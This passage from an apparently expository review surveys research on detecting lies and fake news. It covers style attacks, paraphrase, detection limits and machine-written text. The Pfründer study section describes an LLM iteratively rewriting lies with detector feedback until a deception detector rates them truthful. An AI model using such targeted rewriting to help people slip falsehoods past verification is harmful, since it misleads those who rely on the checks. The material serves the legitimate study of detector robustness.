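An accuracy of 7% means the detector learned the planted property almost perfectly and applied it backwards. After training on texts with added sentiment, DeBERTa became better at telling positive from negative sentences in unrelated datasets. The author's age had little effect, probably because Llama 3 couldn't imitate it convincingly. Human experts couldn't tell which age or gender Llama 3 had been prompted to imitate.

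These figures measure how readily detectors learn a shortcut that researchers plant, not how much existing detectors depend on such shortcuts. Rewriting did little harm when the added properties weren't tied to the labels.

Wan and colleagues conclude that prompted models are robust to shortcuts, which seems to contradict the large falls that Wu and colleagues and Singh and colleagues report. But a prompted model never trains on the altered texts, so it can't learn the planted pattern. It can still have associations from pretraining, such as one between tabloid prose and falsehood, which the publisher attack exploits. The prompted models were also already only 54% to 59% accurate, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

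### Newer models and celebrity news

Researchers can also test models on real tabloid articles, without an artificial attack. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models true articles from GossipCop, of which 1,421 were entertainment news and 379 were hard news on subjects such as crime and court cases. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, all much newer than those in the style-attack studies. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rewrote 50 of the entertainment articles as hard news.

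| Model | Entertainment articles called fake | Hard news called fake | Of 50 originals, called fake | Of 50 rewrites, called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0 | 1 |

Two of the models rated entertainment news as noticeably less trustworthy than hard news. If style were the main reason, a sober rewrite should have raised the ratings, but it made no overall difference for DeepSeek and may have lowered GPT-5.2's ratings. The rewrites were 40% shorter and kept only about half of the names of people, places and organisations, so missing detail may explain any drop in GPT-5.2's ratings. With 50 articles, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

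DeepSeek's verdicts also varied between runs. When Lai reran it on the 249 entertainment articles it had wrongly called fake, with the same prompt and settings meant to minimise randomness, its verdict changed on 94 of them. Chance rather than style could therefore explain why it called three original articles fake but accepted the rewritten versions.

The models' stated reasons had more to do with the subject than the writing style. In a sample of 85 errors by DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, Lai found 35 where the stated reason was that claims about private life can't be verified and 27 where it was that entertainment journalism is unreliable in general. Six errors were in both groups. Telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment fact-checker corrected 77 of 155 errors, though some of those verdicts might have changed without the instruction. The same instruction corrected only 3 of 33 errors for GPT-5.2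 and introduced 7 new ones.

The very low error rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on true articles do not show that they can detect false ones, because a model that labelled every article true would make no errors on this test. Lai reports results on false articles only for DeepSeek, which identified 51% of 347 false entertainment stories. Combined with its 17.5% error rate on true ones, this gives an accuracy of about 67% on a balanced set.

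The study also did not test whether these four models would accept a false story written in the style of CNN, because it restyled only true articles. In a survey of work up to June 2026, Wei and colleagues found far less research on how language models fail as detectors than on how people misuse them to produce misinformation, although the number of studies on detection failures is rising.

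## Why paraphrase makes lies pass as truths

Rewriting a news article in another publisher's style can reverse a detector's classification, and rewording a personal statement can do the same. A lie is still a lie after rewording because its author still doesn't believe it, but a detector that flagged the original may classify the new version as truthful.

### How rewording shifts a score

In a linear detector's score, *z* = *w* · *x* + *b*, rewording replaces the feature counts *x* with new ones, *x*′. This changes the score by

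Δ*z* = *w* · (*x*′ − *x*).

The cut-off is zero, so a lie with a score of −0.5 passes as truthful once paraphrasing raises its score by more than 0.5. The formula does not account for what the text means or whether its author believes it.

Suppose a word-count detector has a constant *b* of −0.5, a weight of 0.8 for "ago", and a weight of zero for the other words in this example. In July, someone who has never been to Italy writes, "In June, my wife and I went to Italy." The score is −0.5, which the logistic function converts to a 38% probability that the sentence is truthful. "A month ago, my wife and I went to Italy" makes the same false claim, but its score is 0.3 and its probability is 57%.

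Whether a rewrite succeeds depends on which way the classifier's weights make each change move the score. Suppose a rewrite changes 25 features, and each change moves the score by 0.1. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.1 × √25, or 0.5, with up and down equally likely. If all the changes move the score in the same direction, it moves by 2.5.

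Someone who knows the weights can cause this deliberately, and someone who sees only the scores can get close by trial and error. It can also happen by accident, because language models tend to give everything they rewrite the same polished style. If a detector associates that style with honesty, rewriting a text moves its score towards "truthful". A transformer has no fixed weight for each word, but the same reasoning applies approximately to small changes in its score.

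### What counts as a valid rewrite

A detector is easy to fool if the rewritten text can change the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the usual conditions for a fair test into four groups. The rewrite should keep the meaning, be grammatical, share enough characters with the original, and not look altered. Which conditions apply depends on the use. A paraphrase, for example, doesn't need to share many characters with its original. In deception research, length also matters because it is a cue.

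Readers can rate on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and Morris and colleagues propose a minimum average of 4, which stands for "agree". Software can check grammar. To test whether rewrites look altered, readers can try to pick them out from a mixture of real and rewritten texts, where 50% accuracy means that they can't tell. Software can also estimate similarity of meaning from the embeddings *u* and *v* of the two texts:

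cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Texts with a high similarity can still differ in meaning, since adding "not" to one sentence of a long story may barely change the story's embedding.

These checks can greatly change the results. Morris and colleagues examined two programs that replace words with synonyms until a classifier wrongly labels a review positive or negative. Readers gave the rewrites average scores of only 3.28 and 2.70 for preserving meaning. One rewrite changed a film's "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". When the researchers made the first program, TextFooler, follow stricter rules on meaning and grammar, its success rate on short film reviews fell from 87% to 11%.

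People who reword a text to fool a classifier also often change the opinion it expresses. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 crowdworkers replace individual words in film reviews to fool a classifier. They succeeded with 49% of the reviews, but other readers judged that only 58% of those still expressed the original opinion. So only about 28% of all the reviews fooled the classifier and kept their original opinion. TextFooler reached about 92% by the same standard. That standard is looser than requiring the full meaning to survive.

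In deception research, changes of meaning matter more for truths than for lies. A true story is no longer entirely true if the person rewriting it changes what happened, but the label on an invented story stays correct because the story is still invented.

### Rewrites aimed at people and at a machine

Kleinberg and colleagues tested rewriting on 505 autobiographical stories, 243 recalled and 262 invented. The stories come from Hippocorpus, a collection Sap, Horvitz and colleagues introduced in *Recollection versus Imagination*. In the first of two studies, GPT-4 Turbo (2023) rewrote the invented stories to seem truthful, producing a general version and one with added details that nobody could check. The recalled stories were left unchanged.

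The researchers then recruited 981 people, some of whom rated honesty while others rated only detail. They also tested a fine-tuned FLAN-T5 and a support vector machine that counted 321 words and short phrases. For people, the table shows how far apart their average ratings of recalled and invented stories were. A negative *d* means they rated the invented stories higher.

| Judge | Original stories | General rewrite | Rewrite with added details |
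|---|---|---|---|
| People rating honesty (*d*) | −0.07 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| People rating detail (*d*) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Word-count detector (accuracy) | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned FLAN-T5 (accuracy) | 78% | 71% | 77% |

The word-count detector was unaffected. FLAN-T5 lost seven percentage points on the general rewrites because it recognised only 65% of the invented stories, down from 80%. Yet the rewriting had shortened those stories from an average of 275 words to 206, which should have made them look more like lies, since recalled stories were originally longer than invented ones.

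The paper concludes that rewriting made the detailedness heuristic ineffective, because 0.21 is not significantly different from zero. But the 99% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.54 for the original stories and −0.02 to 0.44 for the general rewrites, so the effect may hardly have changed. The value of 0.09 is also doubtful, since the average ratings in the same table imply about 0.23.

The second study gives clearer evidence. This time GPT-4o (2024) produced one version of each story aimed at people who look for detail and another aimed at the word-count detector. For the second version, GPT-4o received a short description of the detector, its ten most important features and its score for each story.

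| Rewrite aimed at | People rating detail (*d*) | Word-count detector (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.04 | 63% |
| The detector | 0.36 | 51% |

Each version fooled its own target and had little or no effect on the other. The detector's accuracy fell to chance because it recognised only 55% of the invented stories, down from 80%. Its accuracy on the recalled stories, which GPT-4o hadn't changed, stayed at 46%. The AUC was 0.48, so moving the cut-off wouldn't have helped.

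The rewrites passed both of the paper's checks on meaning. Their average embedding similarity to the originals was 0.91 for the version aimed at people and 0.95 for the version aimed at the detector. Another 244 people rated how realistically each story followed from a short summary of the event, and the two versions averaged 3.83 and 3.85, against 3.89 for the originals. This second check is lenient, because a different story invented from the same summary could also pass. The labels are correct even if a rewrite changed the story, because every rewritten story was invented.

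### What the time expressions show

The detector's ten most important features were "ago", "year", "event", "recent", "month ago", "memor" (the stem of "memory" and "memorable"), "day", "also", "week ago" and "last". Seven of them concern time. The paper doesn't report whether each feature indicated a recalled or an invented story.

Time expressions could be a real cue, as Reality Monitoring predicts, since someone who attended a wedding knows how long ago it was. But the pattern could also come from how Sap and colleagues collected the stories. They asked one group to describe a memorable event from the past six months and say how many weeks or months ago it happened. The other group invented stories from summaries and wasn't asked that question. "Event" and "memorable" also repeat words from the first group's instructions, so nine of the ten features could be partly artifacts of the task.

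A later analysis of the same collection is inconclusive. In *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022) found that invented stories scored 15% lower for time words. But invented stories scored lower in nearly every category, including 11% lower for function words such as "the" and "to". They were also 11% shorter, so length may account for much of the difference in time words. In a better test, researchers would ask both groups to say when the event happened, or ask neither.

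Whichever explanation is right, these features are easy to change without changing the story. They may also explain why general rewriting had no effect on the word-count detector. In one example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the general rewrite changed "One month ago" to "Last month", replacing some of the important features with another. In a second example, it kept "About three weeks ago". If most general rewrites were similar, they kept much of what the detector relies on.

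### People against a language model

A fine-tuned detector appeared fairly robust in the first study by Kleinberg and colleagues, but none of the rewrites in that study targeted it. Pfründer and colleagues tested targeted rewrites in their October 2026 paper, using the same 505 stories and a fine-tuned ModernBERT. They had 330 people and Llama 3.3 (2024) try to reverse the detector's verdicts in both directions. Each attacker had up to ten attempts per statement and saw the detector's new verdict and confidence after each attempt. The rewrites had to keep the meaning, be grammatical and stay within 20 words of the original length.

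The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Attacker | Lies that passed as truthful | Truths that the detector called deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69 of 131 (52.7%) | 48 of 92 (52.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 145 of 160 (90.6%) | 5 of 118 (4.2%) |

Llama was much better than people at disguising lies but almost completely unable to make truths look deceptive. It also needed fewer attempts to reach its best result on lies, about 2.4 on average compared with 4.2 for people.

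The totals are below 330 because the researchers excluded 52 of Llama's attempts, in which at least one rewrite was too short, and 37 people who failed attention checks. They had 349 readers rate how realistically each text followed from its summary. Llama's rewrites averaged 3.66, about the same as the originals at 3.56, but people's averaged only 3.15. The researchers removed the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings, so the table covers the more faithful ones.

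Some of the human successes may still be questionable, because people could have added falsehoods to some of the 48 truths that the detector called deceptive. Of the 49 people whose main strategy was changing details, 36 succeeded, compared with 34 of the 82 who described general rephrasing. Changing details can mean inventing them as well as leaving them out, and an invented detail, which makes a true story partly false, could easily go unnoticed when the story is compared with a short summary.

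### Rewording without trying to deceive

To separate the effect of rewording from that of deliberate disguise, Pfründer and colleagues had Llama paraphrase the same statements once, without mentioning deception or a detector. This made 35.4% of the lies pass as truthful. When the prompt stated the goal, 53.8% passed on the first attempt, and further attempts with feedback raised that to 90.6%. A liar would rarely see a detector's score, so the single-attempt results are probably closer to practice.

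Plain paraphrasing reversed this detector's verdict on only 0.8% of the truths. An honest person who asked a language model to tidy up a statement would therefore rarely have been misjudged as a result, but a liar who did the same might escape detection without meaning to. The researchers suggest that retelling, translating or summarising a lie could have a similar effect, but they tested only paraphrase.

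Part of the effect may be regression to the mean. The researchers used only statements that the detector had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. Some of that confidence was probably due to accidents of wording, so almost any rewording would tend to reduce it. Plain paraphrasing lowered confidence by 32 percentage points for lies but only 1 point for truths. At first sight, the truths seem to rule out regression to the mean, but two effects could have cancelled out. Suppose any rewording lowers confidence by *r* points, and Llama's style also moves every text *s* points towards "truthful". For lies the effects add up, and for truths they oppose each other:

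*r* + *s* = 32 and *r* − *s* = 1.

This gives 16.5 points for *r* and 15.5 for *s*, so regression to the mean could account for about half the effect on lies. The split is rough because many truths already scored near 100% and couldn't rise much further. Regression to the mean can't explain why Llama did better when it knew the goal, since both versions started from the same statements.

### Why accuracy collapsed while AUC stayed at 0.77

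Llama's attacks left the detector with 46% accuracy but an AUC of 0.77, which is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two honest statements have truth scores of 90% and 85%, and two lies have 20% and 10%. If rewriting raises the lies' scores to 70% and 60%, the detector labels all four statements as true and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Both honest statements still rank above both lies, so the AUC remains 1.

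The detector's confidence in its original verdict started between 80% and 100% for every statement. Rewriting lowered it by an average of 59 points for lies and 9 for truths, so the average truth score was between about 59% and 79% for rewritten lies and between 71% and 91% for rewritten truths. Each attack ended as soon as the verdict changed, so Llama could not raise a lie's score further once it had passed 50%. This helped keep the average for lies below the average for truths.

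The detector's accuracy looks slightly worse than guessing because 58% of the statements were lies. With equal numbers of lies and truths, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 53%.

Pfründer and colleagues give an AUC of 0.86 before the attacks and 0.77 after Llama's, but these values come from different sets of statements, and comparing them understates the effect. The 0.86 covers all 505 test statements, whereas the attackers rewrote only statements the model had classified correctly and confidently. In that group, every truth had a truth score of at least 80% and every lie had one of at most 20%. Every truth therefore ranked above every lie, and both AUC and accuracy were exactly 1 before the attacks. Llama's rewrites reduced the group's AUC from 1 to 0.77, and people's rewrites reduced it to 0.59.

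A higher cut-off could recover some of the lost accuracy. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, an AUC of 0.77 allows about 70% accuracy. But whoever set the cut-off would need labelled examples and would need to know that the statements were rewrites. That cut-off would also wrongly flag honest people whose unedited statements scored just above 50%.

A separate classifier could identify rewrites before the deception detector judges them. Logistic regression using 30 simple language measures distinguished Llama's rewrites from the originals without error on 114 test texts, and people's rewrites with 70% accuracy. But identifying a machine rewrite doesn't show that the statement is a lie, because honest people use language models too. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest adding rewritten statements to the detector's training data instead.

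### Why Llama succeeded in only one direction

Pfründer and colleagues suggest that the detector defaults to "truthful" when it finds no signs of lying, much as people do according to truth-default theory. A thorough rewrite can remove many such signs at once, whereas making a truth look deceptive requires adding them. But the detector showed no general truth bias. It correctly classified 83% of lies and 73% of truths among the 505 original statements, so it leaned slightly towards "deceptive". When people rewrote statements, they changed the detector's classification of truths as often as that of lies. If the detector had a strong default towards "truthful", lies should have been much easier for them to disguise.

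The difference therefore seems to come mainly from how Llama rewrites. The researchers also suggest that language models lack a good representation of deceptive cues, perhaps because they are trained to treat honesty largely as factual accuracy. The use of words about thinking, such as "think" and "because", fits this idea. People used fewer of them when disguising lies (down 0.9 percentage points) and more when disguising truths (up 1.9). Llama used fewer in both cases (down 1.4 points for lies and 2.3 for truths), so it changed truths in the wrong direction.

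Llama might still be able to describe the cues, even if it writes polished prose whenever it has to produce natural, grammatical text. Giving it a list of the cues would help to show whether it lacks this information or just doesn't apply it. Gemma 4 (2026) and Qwen 3 (2025) also reduced the detector's confidence more for lies (46 and 35 points) than for truths (10 and 17 points), so the pattern isn't unique to Llama, though it was weaker for Qwen. All three are open models that worked without examples or a separate reasoning stage, and more capable models might be better at making truths look deceptive.

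Llama's style may also happen to suit this detector. The table compares the differences Sap and colleagues found between recalled and invented stories with the changes Llama made. Analytical style is a LIWC score for formal, logical writing.

| Feature | Recalled compared with invented stories | Change in Llama's rewrites | Rewrites move towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words about thinking | Fewer (*d* = 0.30) | Fewer | Recalled |
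| Analytical style | More (*d* = 0.26) | More | Recalled |
| Positive emotion words | Fewer (*d* = 0.22) | More | Invented |
| Concrete words | More (*d* = 0.13) | Fewer | Invented |

The two largest differences favour a "truthful" verdict. Analytical style changed by 27 points on a 100-point scale, whereas people's rewrites hardly changed it. This is consistent with Llama's style matching the detector's cues by accident, but nobody has tested whether these features changed the verdicts. ModernBERT was trained on crowdworkers' own prose, so it may also have reacted unpredictably to polished text unlike its training data.

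Attacks on one detector don't show how vulnerable others are. The general rewrites that Kleinberg and colleagues used did not affect their word-count detector but lowered FLAN-T5's recognition of lies by 15 percentage points, even though both were trained on the same collection as ModernBERT. The studies can't be compared exactly because they differ in many ways, including which language model did the rewriting and whether the detector saw the whole story.

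ModernBERT's cues were also specific to this kind of story. It was only 51% to 59% accurate on hotel reviews, opinion essays, plans and court transcripts, and it classified 92% of honest opinion essays as deceptive. Llama's success therefore doesn't show that its rewrites would convince a person, and Pfründer and colleagues didn't test them on human judges.

Attacking detectors trained on other kinds of statement would show whether the asymmetry is general. In the opinions that Loconte, Russo and colleagues studied, words about thinking signalled honesty. If a detector trained on those opinions relied on such words, the same polished rewriting could make honest opinions look deceptive.

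## True and false text written by language models

A language model that rewords a human lie can remove cues that a detector relies on. If a model writes the original text, those cues may never arise. The person who requests the text may still intend to deceive, but their guilt, effort or lack of real memories doesn't shape the sentences. A model might also deceive without any person intending it to, but that is a separate problem.

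### Why false sentences can sound like true ones

The theories behind verbal cues all rely on what a human liar experiences, such as the effort of inventing a story or the wish to keep a distance from it. A language model uses the same process to produce both true and false sentences. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that models therefore write in a consistent style whatever their users' motives.

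In one example, the language model Grover answered questions about a news story on Argentina's president, Cristina Fernandez. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect, it wrongly named Hilda Duhalde, an opponent of the president. When asked what farmers said higher taxes do, it correctly answered that they affect grain farmers. A publisher's intent to deceive or inform readers would affect only which answer they chose to publish, not how Grover wrote it.

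A model's style depends on its prompt. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) first asked ChatGPT to generate a fake news article with a title. The results scored 1% to 3% on a measure of similarity to false news written by people. When the prompt included the title and description of an existing false article, the score rose to about 72%. If researchers use one prompt for true texts and another for false ones, a detector can learn to tell the prompts apart.

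### A limit on every detector

The more true and false texts overlap, the less accurately any detector can separate them. Total variation distance (TV) measures how little they overlap. If *P*(*s*) is the probability that a true text is *s*, and *Q*(*s*) is the probability that a false text is *s*, then

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*)|.

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. The best possible balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of true and false texts that a detector recognises, is

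(1 + TV) / 2.

This follows from Le Cam's lemma, which *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies to telling human text from machine text. If a detector wrongly calls a share *α* of true texts false and a share *β* of false texts true, then by the lemma *α* + *β* is at least 1 − TV. Balanced accuracy is 1 − (*α* + *β*)/2, so it can't exceed (1 + TV)/2. A detector reaches this limit if it chooses the larger of *P*(*s*) and *Q*(*s*) for each text. AUC has a similar limit, ½ + TV − TV²/2, which *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) also derives.

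As an example, suppose a detector sees only how long an answer is:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| False answers | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The total variation distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2), or 0.2, so balanced accuracy can't exceed 60%. The detector reaches 60% by labeling short answers true, long answers false, and the rest at random.

The limit depends on what information the detector uses. A complete statement with a clear meaning can't be both true and false, so the total variation distance (TV) between true and false statements is 1, and someone who knew every relevant fact could separate them perfectly. A detector that uses only style is limited by the TV between the styles of true and false texts, which could be close to zero. For example, "The meeting is on Monday" and "The meeting is on Tuesday" have the same style, but at most one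 of them is true.

Ignoring sampling error, if a detector has a balanced accuracy of *A*, TV is at least 2*A* − 1. A score of 71% means TV is at least 0.42. A score of 53% means it is at least 0.06, but it could be much higher, because a better detector might find differences that this one missed.

Chakraborty and colleagues add that detection becomes easier with many texts from the same source. For *n* independent texts, TV approaches 1 roughly as 1 − e^(−*nI*), where *I* is larger when the two distributions differ more. Suppose 53% of false texts and 47% of true ones contain some cue. Checking one text for the cue gives 53% accuracy, but counting how many of about 450 texts contain it gives 90%. This only works if the source's texts are all true or all false, so a propagandist who mixes the two could avoid detection.

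### Recognising the machine but missing the falsehood

Schuster and colleagues were the first to show clearly that a detector can recognise machine-written text and still struggle to tell whether it is true. They fine-tuned a Grover-based detector separately for each task.

In one test, Grover answered questions about CNN stories. The researchers discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled an answer false if any part of it was false. They also deleted the sentence containing the correct answer from each story. In another test, they changed *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and adding the same number elsewhere, using the language model GPT-2 to find plausible places. One altered article reported that Betsy DeVos, the nominee for education secretary, had suggested that some school officials should not be allowed to carry guns to defend against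 grizzly bears, when she had suggested that they should.

| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written articles and articles ending in one machine-written sentence | 95% |
| Human and machine answers | 83% |
| True and false machine answers | 71% |
| Original articles and articles with 2 altered negations | 53% |
| Original articles and articles with 6 altered negations | 65% |
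| Original articles and articles with 10 altered negations | 65% |

The gap between 95% and 71% overstates how much harder it is to recognise falsehood than machine authorship, because the 95% comes from other articles and a different model. For answers to questions, the detector was 83% accurate at recognising machine authorship, 12 points better than at recognising falsehood. Even the 83% may be too high, because the human answers were phrases copied from the stories and so may have looked different from Grover's sentences.

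Answer length partly explains why the detector recognised 71% of false answers. Longer answers have more room for an error, and a single error made an answer false. A classifier that used only length was 56% accurate, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. The detector recognised only 62% of false answers with ten words or fewer.

Two volunteers also judged about 100 answers. The one who had only the text got an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and scored 0.84. Some of the difference could be due to individual skill, since each condition had only one person, but outside sources should help when a false answer sounds just like a true one.

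People did much better than the detector on articles with two altered negations. With the negations highlighted, they recognised 91% of the originals and 59% of the altered articles, a balanced accuracy of 75%. This implies a TV of at least 0.5, far above the 0.06 implied by the detector's 53%. The readers probably noticed claims that made little sense, as in the sentence about the bears. Some of the altered articles may not have been false, since the added negation changed the meaning in only 60% of those that people missed.

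People wrote nearly every word of the altered articles, so that test shows that small edits barely affect style, not that models write true and false text in the same style. The test with Grover's answers is better evidence about that claim, and the detector did better than chance on it. Both Grover and GPT-2 date from 2019 and are far weaker than current models.

### Detectors that mistake machine text for false news

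A detector can also learn to treat all machine-written news as false. Su and colleagues trained ten detectors on true and false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT, but no true articles by ChatGPT. They then tested the detectors on true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The table shows how often three of the detectors were right about articles from GossipCop, the collection of celebrity news.

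| Detector | True, by people | False, by people | False, by ChatGPT | True, paraphrased by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 81% | 78% | 100% | 24% |
| BERT Large | 87% | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| DeBERTa Large | 93% | 68% | 100% | 38% |

RoBERTa labeled 19% of the true articles written by people as false, but 76% of the true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The paraphrases seem to have kept the meaning, since their average embedding similarity to the originals was 0.95. If an honest journalist had used ChatGPT to improve an article, RoBERTa would therefore have been more likely than not to label it false.

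The researchers then added true articles paraphrased by ChatGPT to the training data. On GossipCop, the detectors correctly classified 89% to 95% of such articles, and their detection rate for false articles written by people rose by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the before-and-after comparison leaves out false articles by ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the detectors could separate true from false machine text. Even if they could, the result would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT produced the true articles by paraphrasing complete stories and the false ones by expanding a title and description.

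*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) notes that paraphrasing with a language model can also make false news harder to detect. These findings are compatible because a detector trained on false machine text may treat a polished style as a sign of falsehood, while one trained only on human text may associate that style with reputable news.

### Generated product reviews

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and language models can spot machine-written product reviews. They took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT o1 write another 25, instructing it to vary the length and include slang and a few spelling mistakes. The judges were 288 adults in the UK and seven language models, including o1. Each model judged every review three times.

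| Judge | Human-written reviews recognised | Machine-written reviews recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 36% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 87% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 31% |

People were right 50.8% of the time, and none of the models did better than 50%. ChatGPT o1 recognised its own reviews in only 1 of 75 attempts.

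Both people and models relied on cues that had little to do with who wrote a review. People tended to judge highly rated reviews to be machine-written, so their accuracy rose with the rating for machine-written reviews (a correlation of 0.75) and fell for human-written ones (−0.72). The models tended to label long reviews as human-written, so their accuracy rose with length for human-written reviews (0.85) and fell for machine-written ones (−0.47). Such cues change which reviews a judge gets right but don't improve overall accuracy.

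The researchers told participants that "fake" meant written by AI, so the experiment measured how well they could recognize AI-written text rather than deception. An honest buyer's review would count as fake if a chatbot wrote it from the buyer's notes, and a review that a seller paid someone to invent would count as real.

The experiment also doesn't show that machine-written reviews have no detectable traces. None of the seven models had been fine-tuned for the task, and 50 reviews are a small sample. Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* that trained detectors can do well on text from language models and subjects included in their training, but usually do much worse on new ones. A similar problem affects DetectGPT, which changes some of a text's words and checks whether a language model then assigns the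 text a lower probability. When it used GPT-J for this check, its AUC was 0.92 on text by GPT-J but only 0.6 on text by GPT-2.

### When honest writers use the same tools

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text becomes less useful for finding falsehood as more honest writers use language models. By Bayes' rule, learning that a machine wrote an article multiplies the odds that it is false by the share of false articles that are machine-written, divided by the share of true articles that are machine-written.

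Suppose 5% of articles are false and machines wrote 60% of those. The table shows how much machine authorship then reveals.

| True articles written by machines | Odds of falsehood multiplied by | Machine-written articles that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 76% |
| 9% | 6.7 | 26% |
| 30% | 2 | 10% |
| 60% | 1 | 5% |

In the last row, knowing that a machine wrote an article doesn't help determine whether the article is true. If honest writers used language models more than propagandists did, machine authorship would even be weak evidence that an article is true.

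*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used the commercial detector Pangram, which classified 9.1% of recent newspaper articles as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI. The 9.1% figure depends on Pangram's accuracy and doesn't show what the AI contributed to articles with mixed authorship. It also dates from 2025, so current use may be higher.

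Light editing by a language model can trigger some provenance detectors. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on 14,700 samples, including human writing polished by language models. On average, the detectors classified 46% of the samples polished by Llama 2 7B as AI-generated, and 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3. Whether these verdicts are mistakes depends on how much editing makes a text "AI-generated", but polishing a true statement doesn't make it less true.

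*Humanly* (2026) describes human-AI writing as routine and lists several ways of working that a detector can't reliably identify from the finished text. A person may write a draft and have a model polish or translate it, edit a model's draft, or write unaided in a style that resembles a model's. None of these is inherently deceptive, though any of them could produce a false article.

Some verification tools still treat machine authorship as a warning sign. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) presents a tool that estimates how likely each sentence of a text is to be machine-written. Its developers recognise that translation and grammar correction are legitimate uses of language models, and they intend the classifier only for machine text with a malicious purpose, such as spreading misinformation. But the classifier's score doesn't show the purpose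 of the text.

### Judging truth when a machine wrote the text

To test whether judges can recognise falsehood in machine-written text, a study must ask about authorship and truth separately. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 people rate short news texts on one scale from machine to human and another from fake to legitimate. Authorship ratings for human and machine texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, but about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison includes very few human ones.

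People were better at judging the truth of machine-written texts than at recognising that a machine wrote them. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, analysed 2,438 judgements from 504 people. Participants correctly classified 65.8% of the true machine-written texts and 75.1% of the false ones, a balanced accuracy of about 70%, but recognised machine authorship in only 44.6% of the true texts and 58.6% of the false ones. The Grover detector, by contrast, recognised authorship more easily than truth.

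One possible explanation is that people compared the claims with what they already knew. The false texts may also have sounded more sensational, since the researchers varied the style of the prompts. People were more likely to attribute false texts to a machine, so general suspicion may have affected both ratings. The newest of the seven models that wrote the texts was GPT-4o, from 2024.

Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested newer models as detectors. They generated 6,798 false articles, most of them starting from claims on the fact-checking site Snopes. One describes the Three Stooges, a comedy act, performing at halftime during the first Super Bowl. GPT-5 mini wrote the first drafts, except the style imitations, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote. Another model then revised them to make them more convincing. The table shows the share of false articles that three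 of the detectors caught, averaged over two ways of revising the drafts.

| How the article became false | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1, with reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from a topic alone | 11% | 66% | 91% |
| Built around a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
| True claim with small details changed | 2% | 49% | 63% |
| True claim placed in the wrong context | 2% | 45% | 65% |
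| True claim with an invented context | 1% | 51% | 74% |
| False story imitating a real article | 13% | 62% | 76% |

The newer models caught far more false articles than GPT-4o did, but the collection contains no true ones, so a model that called every article false would score 100%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a greater tendency to call any article false, rather than a better ability to tell false articles from true ones.

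The differences between rows are more informative, because general suspicion should affect every row. Gemini 3 Flash caught more than 90% of the articles invented or built around a false claim, but only 63% of those with small details changed. When it was right, its reasoning summaries most often cited factual inconsistencies and wrong names. It caught more articles when the revision added fabricated expert sources than when it added true facts or made the style more journalistic. This suggests that the model relied partly on factual knowledge, though the summaries may not reflect its actual reasons. Some articles with small changes may contain so little false information that their labels are debatable.

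A fuller test would have the same model write both true and false articles from similar prompts, and would report errors on both. *LiveFact* (2026) does part of this by using a language model to write its true claims from evidence in several news reports. A detector then can't identify the false claims just by recognising machine-written text, but it could still pick up differences in the text that come from using different prompts for true and false claims.

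## Detecting lies told by language models

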